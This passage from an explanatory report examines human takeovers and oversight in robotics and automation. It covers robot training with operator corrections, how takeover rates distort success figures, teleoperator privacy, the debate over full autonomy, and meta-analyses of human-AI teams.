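Suppose the network predicts that a robot needs another 60 seconds to make a coffee. After the robot moves for five seconds, the network predicts 50 more. The advantage is 60 − (5 + 50) = 5, so the movement was better than expected. If the robot had spilled the grounds and then needed another 70 seconds, the advantage would be −15. The software labels each stretch of movement as good or bad, counts human corrections as good, and trains the model on all the labeled movements. When the robot is working,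 the software prompts the model for good movements only.

This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks and more than doubled how many of them the robot completed per hour. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding a varied mix of laundry.

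In one test, the group had a robot practice folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up, without any corrections. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. Corrections may therefore matter most early on, when the robot isn't yet good enough to learn from its own successes. During practice, people still judged whether each attempt had succeeded and put things back for the next one.

### How much robots can do without help

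Factories suit robots best, because the same parts arrive in much the same places all day. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported a trial in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The trial was a proof of concept and tested only one kind of work. At two parts a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean about five failures an hour, so a person would have to stay nearby unless the robot could correct most of them itself.

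Narrower machines can be more reliable. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) describes a Chinese robot, PIABOT's G2, that completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error. It also cut the time to make a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. A single trial can't rule out occasional failures, but a failure rate of one in 760 tasks would have produced about three errors.

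Homes are much less predictable. The robot maker Figure tested its latest model in 30 homes that the robot had never seen, and Token Runner reports that it succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical model that hadn't first learned from videos of people. If robots can learn most of what they need from video, companies won't have to put operators into so many homes to collect data.

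General-purpose language models offer another way around the data problem. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model that isn't specialised for robots, but without retries it would complete a chore made up of three such tasks only about 23% of the time. In simulation, a failed grasp also does no damage and no one is standing in the way.

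In *HomeBody*, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected an OpenAI model to a real humanoid robot in a kitchen it hadn't seen before. The robot first explored the room, and the model used the robot's camera images and laser scans to build a virtual copy. The model then chose from a small set of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, grasping an object or opening a drawer. If a skill failed, the model could change its plan.

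In one demonstration, a person asked a robot for some forgotten medicine without saying where it was. The robot remembered which drawer it was in, fetched it and then threw away a spoiled carton. It needed no training data from the kitchen and no human corrections.

Two tasks in one kitchen show that this is possible, but they are too few to tell how often it works. It is also slow. Part of the group's clip of the robot taking an object from a drawer plays at 14 times normal speed.

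Legs may make home and factory robots harder to control than necessary. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026) that humanoids are rarely the best choice for a job today. He prefers wheeled robots for moving objects because they have a stable base and are simpler to control.

### Why takeovers have to be counted

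A success rate doesn't mean much until we know what happened when a person stepped in. Suppose a robot attempts 100 chores. It finishes 70 alone, an operator rescues 22, and the other eight fail. All of these figures would be accurate:

| What the company counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All chores finished, with or without help | 92% |
| Chores finished, leaving out those with a takeover | 90% |
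| Chores finished without help, out of all 100 | 70% |

The gap can be much larger. In the Assistron study, people and the robot model together finished most of the steps, but the model alone finished few.

Agility Robotics, whose Digit humanoids move plastic totes in warehouses, reports about 98% accuracy "while on-task" at its best-known site. The robots have moved more than 100,000 totes there since 2024, so they clearly do useful work. But depending on what counts as "on-task", they could reach 98% with very different amounts of human help. Nexithon Technologies points out that nobody publishes the share of tasks that need a person, or how many totes each robot moves per hour.

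Figure's rule is stricter because any attempt that needs a safety intervention counts as a failure. But such a rule doesn't measure the time people spend watching in case something goes wrong. A buyer would learn more from how many minutes people spend steering, answering questions or standing by per hour of robot work.

Buyers learn even less from promotional videos. In October 2026 Token Runner checked ten videos from six robot makers. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing a robot acting autonomously. One was partly labelled, five were unlabelled, and the last had no captions to check. Viewers can't tell from an unlabelled video whether a person was controlling the robot, though several of the unlabelled ones showed movements that a robot could well have made alone. In July, a video showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. According to *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*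 (钟, 2026), the magazine Wired learned that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely.

### Working inside someone else's home

Training robots can be dull work. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day controlling a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee. Training a policy takes many examples of the same movement. The work gives operators little variety and no say in the task, and those who do it well help build software that may replace them.

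Operators who only rescue robots have more varied work, but less control over its pace. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 on workers in Manila who looked after robots that restocked Japanese convenience stores. Each worker watched about 50 robots, which needed help about 4% of the time, for instance after dropping a bottle. The worker then put on a VR headset and took over. The workers earned between $250 and $315 a month. Remote control lets companies hire wherever wages are lowest, which raises questions about which country's labour laws apply and who pays when an operator breaks something.

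In a home, the operator also sees things that a warehouse worker doesn't. Software that blurs people can hide the faces and bodies it detects, but not a bank letter or a packet of pills on the table. BGR notes that 1X's operators can hear the home as well as see it. Guests and children may also be in the room, and the owner's consent doesn't mean they have agreed.

Household cleaners also see private things, and many people trust them with a key, but a cleaner doesn't normally record the visit, and the family knows who came. A robot could come close to this if it always showed when a person was connected, kept a record the owner could read, and let anyone in the room disconnect the operator. Lit rings on NEO's head show its status, and 1X lets owners block remote control. Those features protect people best if they run on the robot itself, where a mistake or a break-in at the company can't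 easily override them.

### A training stage or a permanent service

1X describes NEO as "built for full autonomy", and full autonomy is Tau's long-term goal too. On this view, operators teach the robots, and the sooner the robots can work without them, the more successful the operators have been. HIL-SERL supports this view because its robots soon stopped needing corrections. The progress of Figure's model and HomeBody also supports it, because it suggests that robots can apply some of what they have learned to new homes.

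Steve Crowe, an editor at The Robot Report, thinks remotely operated robots are already a worthwhile product. *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025) suggests placing robots in homes, hotels and care facilities and having workers miles away operate them. Customers would get a cleaning service that works now, and 1X would get regular income while collecting data. Crowe expects this to lead to reliable autonomy eventually, so he sees doing the work and collecting data as compatible uses of an operator.

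If one person pilots one robot, the customer pays for a cleaner's time plus an expensive machine, and a cleaner on the spot is probably faster. The service makes sense where the worker is far away, where the customer would rather not have a stranger there in person, or where the robot does most of the job alone. Warehouses face similar financial pressure. Nexithon Technologies reports that GXO, which runs the site where Digit moves totes, hasn't yet made a return on its humanoids.

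Nieves goes further than Crowe and expects people to remain involved permanently. He said in 2024 that a warehouse robot that had learned every product would work alone "for about two days" before new packaging confused it. His company sells human help, so he has a reason to think so. Models have since become much better at handling unfamiliar objects, which weakens his packaging argument.

His example of the burst box is a better argument. The robot could pick up the loose items, but that would be a mistake because nobody wanted it to. Similar questions come up often in homes, such as whether a drawing on the floor is rubbish. But the owner knows the answer and could reply to a question on a phone. This is a reason to keep asking people, but much less of a reason to keep a company's employees looking through the robot's cameras.

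Better robots also make it cheaper to keep a person available to help. Nieves said that a typical intervention took about six seconds and that his customers' robots made at least 25 picks a minute, or 1,500 an hour. If 1% of picks need help, each robot takes up 90 seconds of a person's time per hour, so one worker could serve at most 40 robots. If 0.1% need help, the limit rises to 400, and the worker's wage is a tiny part of the cost of each pick. At that point a company has little to gain from removing the last person and may lose a useful safeguard. However, as with robotaxis, a fault that stops every robot at once would overwhelm whoever is on duty.

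1X should be able to tell from its own records whether NEO's operators are needed temporarily or as a lasting part of the service. If they are mainly training the robots, the minutes of human control per chore should fall from month to month, including in homes where a robot has just arrived. If the figure drops only in homes where operators have already controlled the robot many times, each new customer will need the same help again.

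## What the cases share, and the argument over full autonomy

The eight cases differ in who acts by default, who can overrule the other, how long the person has to take over, and what happens if the person doesn't respond.

| Case | Who acts by default | Who can overrule | Time for a takeover | If the person doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive arm | The user and the software together | The user, unless the software's share is too large | Usually as long as the user likes | Stops, waits or carries on, depending on the design |
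| Compliant arm | The robot | Anyone who pushes hard enough | None needed, since the arm gives way on contact | Carries on within its force limits |
| Disaster robot | The robot, in steps the operator has chosen | The operator, and in some experiments the software | Minutes if it is standing still, a second or less if it is falling | Usually waits |
| Surgical robot | The surgeon, or the robot during an approved step | The surgeon, except at a software boundary | About half a second to stop a slip, no limit before an approval | Teleoperated instruments stay still, but an automated step carries on |
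| Aircraft guard | The pilot | The software for a few seconds, though the pilot can interrupt | A second or two | Auto GCAS recovers the aircraft; the original MCAS kept pushing the nose down |
| Supervised car | The car | The driver | Often a second or two, with no warning | May crash |
| Robotaxi | The car | The car, which can reject a remote worker's advice | Seconds to minutes | Waits, sometimes in the road |
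| Home or factory robot | The robot for familiar jobs, a remote worker for others | The worker or the owner | Usually as long as the job needs | Leaves the job unfinished |

The last column matters more than how much the machine does by itself. A robotaxi does more by itself than a supervised car, but a person can help it more easily because it can usually wait for an answer. If a machine can stop safely, its helper can be slow, distant or busy with something else. Otherwise, somebody has to act within a second or two, which a person who has just looked up from a phone rarely manages.

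Machines usually override people only briefly and for a single purpose, such as keeping an aircraft clear of the ground or a cutting tool within the planned cut, while people supervising machines have to be ready to correct almost any mistake for hours at a time. The machine's narrower job is easier to test and to do well. MCAS also had a narrow job, however, and its designers didn't limit how often it could act.

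As machines improve, people control fewer movements and make more decisions. Some decisions are the person's to make, such as which cup they want. Others are questions of fact, such as whether a school bus has its signals on, and better software could take those over.

### The case for keeping people involved

David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT, argues against full autonomy in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). He draws on the deep sea, space, air warfare and airliners, where people have long depended on robots because they can't easily go themselves. Engineers in these fields often planned for full autonomy, then added human control once their machines were in use.

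In a talk at Google that year, Mindell said the engineers of the Apollo computer first imagined two buttons, one for going to the Moon and one for coming home. The astronauts ended up with a much richer set of controls. During the first Moon landing, Neil Armstrong switched the computer to a less automated mode, in which it still helped him control the craft's tilt and rate of descent. Popular accounts wrongly say that he turned it off and landed by hand.

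Mindell tells a similar story about James Kinsey, an engineer at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. Kinsey wanted an underwater vehicle to find hot springs on the seabed by following faint traces in the water. He later decided that this was probably the wrong kind of autonomy, because it would require context that the vehicle might not have. The vehicle would also be hard to monitor, because if it suddenly turned south-west, the people on the ship couldn't tell whether it was following a trail or had broken down.

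Mindell's ideal is a "perfect five", the middle of Sheridan's ten-level scale, where people can turn automatic functions on and off as the situation changes. Takeovers are therefore essential to the design. In the Air France crash of 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the automation handed control to the pilots. Mindell thinks the software could have used its other data to hold the aircraft steady for a while, giving the crew time to work out what was wrong.

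These examples are better evidence about exploration than about driving. On an expedition, the goal changes with each discovery, and many experts share a few expensive machines. Mindell told MIT News in 2017 that some drones need hundreds of people to operate them, but no taxi company could afford to staff its cars that way.

Dizikes (2015), in *Should cars be fully driverless?*, reports that Mindell predicted fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. Supervised cars still greatly outnumber robotaxis, so he may be right about sales. But he also thought it unsafe for people to sleep while their car drove, and Waymo's crash record counts against that. He was right that people would stay involved, but part of this claim could never be wrong, because he calls a machine independent of all human direction useless, and even a fully autonomous taxi needs someone to tell it where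 to go.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), object to the concept of autonomy because they think it combines two separate things. *Self-sufficiency* is how well a machine can manage without help, and *self-directedness* is how much freedom people give it. People trust a machine too much when they give it more freedom than it can handle, but they can also give it too little freedom. NASA, for instance, had a large team of engineers direct its early Mars rovers in detail because it didn't fully trust what the rovers could do alone.

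Bradshaw's group, like Parasuraman and colleagues, argues that automation changes people's work. The owner of a household robot no longer does the chore but has to set goals, check progress and correct mistakes. Even when a machine saves effort, people may not get a rest. The group cites the "law of stretched systems", under which organisations use every improvement to demand more or faster work. If a robot saves a nurse an hour of fetching supplies, the hospital may assign the nurse another patient.

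The group accepts that keeping people out makes sense for some factory jobs, but concludes that full autonomy is "barely possible". That conclusion depends on defining full autonomy as the ability to cope with every task and situation, which, as they point out, no person can do either. If full autonomy only means doing a task within stated conditions, many machines have it. The points about people's work still apply to those machines.

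Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that more automation need not mean less human control. He plots the two on separate axes and wants most complex systems to score high on both. One of his examples is a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers. A simple pump gives a fixed dose, and a more automated one sets the dose without accounting for how much pain the patient feels. In his preferred design, the patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more, software calculates a suitable dose and prevents an overdose, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control centre.

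He makes exceptions at both extremes. An airbag must deploy before a person could respond, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a later account of the framework, also treats over-automation and over-control as separate risks.

Automation and human control can both be high when the person and the machine control different things. In a lift, another of Shneiderman's examples, the passenger chooses the floor and the machine handles the movement and the doors. When both control the same thing at once, as the pilots and MCAS did, more control for one means less for the other. Shneiderman also says that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy, so it is hard to test whether a design is high in both.

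Some of this dispute is about words. Shneiderman counts the lift as a success for human control, but it does its whole task without help and so meets the usual definition of full autonomy. The critics also disagree among themselves. Bradshaw's group wants machines to be good "team players", whereas Shneiderman thinks designers should stop treating computers as teammates.

### The case for full autonomy

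The main argument for full autonomy in driving, and the one that persuaded Google, is that people stop watching a machine that works well. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's car project, said in a 2015 TED talk that expecting driver assistance to turn gradually into self-driving was like expecting to fly by practising jumping.

Later research supports the worry about attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies covering 1,482 participants. People supervising a Level 2 car were more likely than people driving by hand to look away from the road and do other things, but on average their mental workload didn't differ significantly. If these findings hold on ordinary roads, supervision makes drivers less attentive without reliably making driving less demanding.

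Human help is also expensive. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. Bradshaw and colleagues, who criticize full autonomy, acknowledge that salaries are usually the largest cost of such systems, and that the US Navy hoped automation would let it run large ships with smaller crews.

Human time also matters in robot learning, because it limits how much a robot can practise. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence who also worked on HIL-SERL, has long studied robots that collect their own training data. In a project he led at Google, published in 2016, up to 14 robot arms made more than 800,000 attempts to grasp objects over two months. Steering every attempt, at ten seconds each, would have taken a person more than 2,200 hours.

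In some places, nobody can help in time. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of NASA's Remote Agent, software designed to run distant spacecraft because commands from Earth would arrive too late in an emergency. A Mars lander takes about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, but a radio signal can take more than 20 minutes each way, so the lander has to do everything itself. Once a rover is safely on the ground, it can wait for instructions, so scientists on Earth choose where it goes.

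Proponents of full autonomy also argue that a person who can override a machine may do so when the machine is right. The developers of Auto GCAS had this problem with disoriented pilots. After Mindell's talk at Google, someone in the audience asked about a driver who takes over in a panic and swerves dangerously, and suggested that the car would at some point have to stop accepting the driver's commands.

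The cases differ in who is put at risk when a person insists on control. A wheelchair user who steers their own robot arm mostly risks spilling a drink, while a driver who insists on steering endangers other people, who have no say. If machines become clearly safer drivers, wanting to stay in control will be a weaker reason for driving by hand on a public road than for steering an assistive arm.

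Machines also keep improving, while the average human driver changes little from decade to decade. A design that relies on human help may suit today's software but limit later versions.

### What happens when people and AI work together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, the group used Hedges' g, which is roughly

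g = (average together − average of the better one alone) / standard deviation

The result was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination did about as well as the 41st percentile of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Compared with people alone, combinations scored +0.64, which puts the average combination at about the 74th percentile of people working alone. The AI usually helped people, but on average the better of the two would have done better alone.

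When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54).

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows how this can happen. The AI was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help.

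These estimates assume that the person and the AI made their mistakes independently. In the review task, when only one of them was right, it was the AI about 69% of the time. The combined score implies that people chose the right answer in only about 60% of those cases, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. In the bird task, people chose correctly in about 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

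The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and machines did worse than the better of the two alone at choosing between fixed options (−0.27). They did slightly better at creating something, such as text or an image (+0.19), but that gain could be due to chance.

An update by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found much the same pattern with generative AI. AI agents searched for studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (+0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, combinations did worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI (−0.35). Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

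These results support the argument that adding a person can worsen the results of a machine that is better at the task, but mostly for systems in which the person and the machine both do the whole task. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (+0.22), but far too uncertain to prove a benefit.

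People and robots usually divide the work more. The user of an assistive arm, for example, chooses the object while the software turns the wrist. In Zhou and colleagues' study of one such arm, the person and the robot model together did much better than either alone. The person was also better than the model, which fits the other pattern. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither could do alone. For example, someone who can't move their arms needs the robot to fetch a drink, but the robot needs a signal from them that they want one.

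Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure for a robot. Suppose that in every 1,000 tasks, a machine working alone makes ten small mistakes and one disastrous mistake, while a machine with a human partner makes 30 small mistakes and 0.2 disastrous ones. The partnership makes almost three times as many mistakes, but if a disaster is 100 times as bad as a small mistake, it does 50 units of harm and the machine alone does 110. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about medicine and bail decisions, where people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

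On the other hand, the experiments probably make supervision look easier than it is. A participant who judges one hotel review after another is always doing the task and doesn't have to watch a machine work perfectly for an hour, then take over in two seconds.

### More automation, and worse takeovers

Another group of experiments varied how much a machine did and looked at what happened when it failed. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, covers 18 of them. It uses Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree:

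tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If an experiment compares three degrees of automation, there are three pairs of degrees to compare. If performance rises with automation in all three pairs, tau is 1, and if it rises in two and falls in one, tau is 1/3. On average, more automation went with better performance while the machine worked (tau = +0.51) and with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). With more automation, people also tended to understand less of what was going on (−0.29).

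Both effects were stronger when the machine went from presenting information to choosing what to do. In six experiments that included this change, the effects averaged +0.68 for normal work and −0.90 for takeovers, although only two of the six seem to have measured takeovers. People who still have to choose the action presumably keep thinking about the situation.

This complicates Mindell's "perfect five". The meta-analysis found no middle level that keeps the benefits of automation without the drawbacks, since each increase seemed to bring some of both. The best level depends on how often the machine fails and how bad a failure is. If more automation saves two minutes on a normal job but adds an hour when it fails, it saves time overall if it fails in fewer than one job in 31. If a failure could kill someone, it has to be far rarer. Poor takeovers also stop being a problem if the machine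 never needs a person to take over, so the same evidence can support either keeping people involved in decisions or not relying on them at all.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings carry over to real workplaces, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They would rather base design principles on observations of complex work. Their doubt is a reasonable objection to using the exact figures, since most participants were students doing simplified tasks. But the general pattern is similar to what happened with supervised cars on real roads.

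*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, found a moderate link between how well people understood a situation and how well they performed. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants did simulated air traffic control with both a simple aid, which highlighted aircraft at risk of conflict, and a more automated one. The study suggests that the highlighting could help people when the more automated aid failed. It also suggests that they relied on the highlighting too much and did worse if it failed as well, so people may need to check a backup too.

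### Ability, safety and responsibility

The dispute often treats three questions as one: what machines can do, which arrangement is safest now, and who should answer for the outcome.

Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, offer a way to measure what a machine can do without deciding who should be in charge. They compare all the ways in which events could unfold under the machine's control with those in which it reaches its goal:

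fulfilment = successful outcomes / all possible outcomes

A robot that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 possible cases has a fulfilment of 0.9, so it needs help with the other 100. A thermostat can have a fulfilment of 1, which makes it completely independent, but only at the very simple job of keeping a room cool.

A high success rate doesn't show which arrangement is safest. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time could be safest alone, with an attentive partner or with a person in full control, depending on which cases make up the other 1% and how people behave around it. Researchers have to test the whole arrangement, including when people are tired, bored or absent. A software update can also change the answer, so evidence from two years ago that supervision was safest may no longer apply.

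Neither question settles who should answer for the outcome. Responsibility doesn't require anyone to be at the controls, though some critics want to keep a person in control because, as Bradshaw and colleagues point out, only people can be held responsible. When a lift fails, investigators look at the manufacturer, the owner and the maintenance company, and nobody expects the passenger to have prevented it. But the people held responsible must have had the information and power to prevent the harm. A supervisor who has neither is in Elish's moral crumple zone, and a company shouldn't be able to avoid blame by hiring such a supervisor.

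People may also want to do things themselves, however good machines become. People still play the piano, even though computers can play it perfectly. This may be the most lasting argument for human involvement, because better robots would not refute it. It applies to a wheelchair user who would rather pour their own drink slowly, but hardly to a warehouse worker who moves plastic totes all day.

### Full autonomy within limits

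A view between the two sides is that a machine should be fully autonomous within a limited domain, while people handle the exceptions. Robotaxis and many warehouse robots work this way. The approach is attractive because engineers can make a task easier by excluding its hardest parts. Suppose a robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 situations. If its makers restrict it to 800 of these, 795 of which it can handle, its success rate rises from 90% to more than 99%, even though the robot itself hasn't improved.

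A person or a system then has to detect when the robot is about to leave its domain. A lift can't leave its shaft, but a city street can become a construction site overnight, and a car that doesn't detect the change won't signal for help.

A fall in requests for help can therefore be misleading. Suppose a car meets 1,000 unusual situations. It handles 900, asks for help with 90 and makes undetected mistakes in ten. Better software handles 990, asks for help with five and makes undetected mistakes in five. Requests have fallen by 94%, but undetected mistakes have only halved. A pattern like this is quite likely, because the remaining situations are the strangest ones, where the software may also be worst at detecting that it needs help.

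The people who handle exceptions also get less practice as exceptions become rarer. If a certain emergency happens once every 10 million miles and a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, the company sees one every two and a half weeks. If it has 200 remote workers, each will handle one about every ten years. The company can use recordings of past cases for training, much as airlines use simulators, but it has to keep paying for this even when the workers seem to have little to do.

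A robot that works well with people may be harder to build than one that works alone. *Autonomy*, part of an online survey of human–robot interaction, notes that a robot working with a person as an equal must be able to act fully autonomously when appropriate, and may need social skills too. Research on full autonomy therefore also helps produce better partners for people. But a company that expects human help to spare it from building the last few abilities its robot lacks may find that a good partnership takes just as much engineering.
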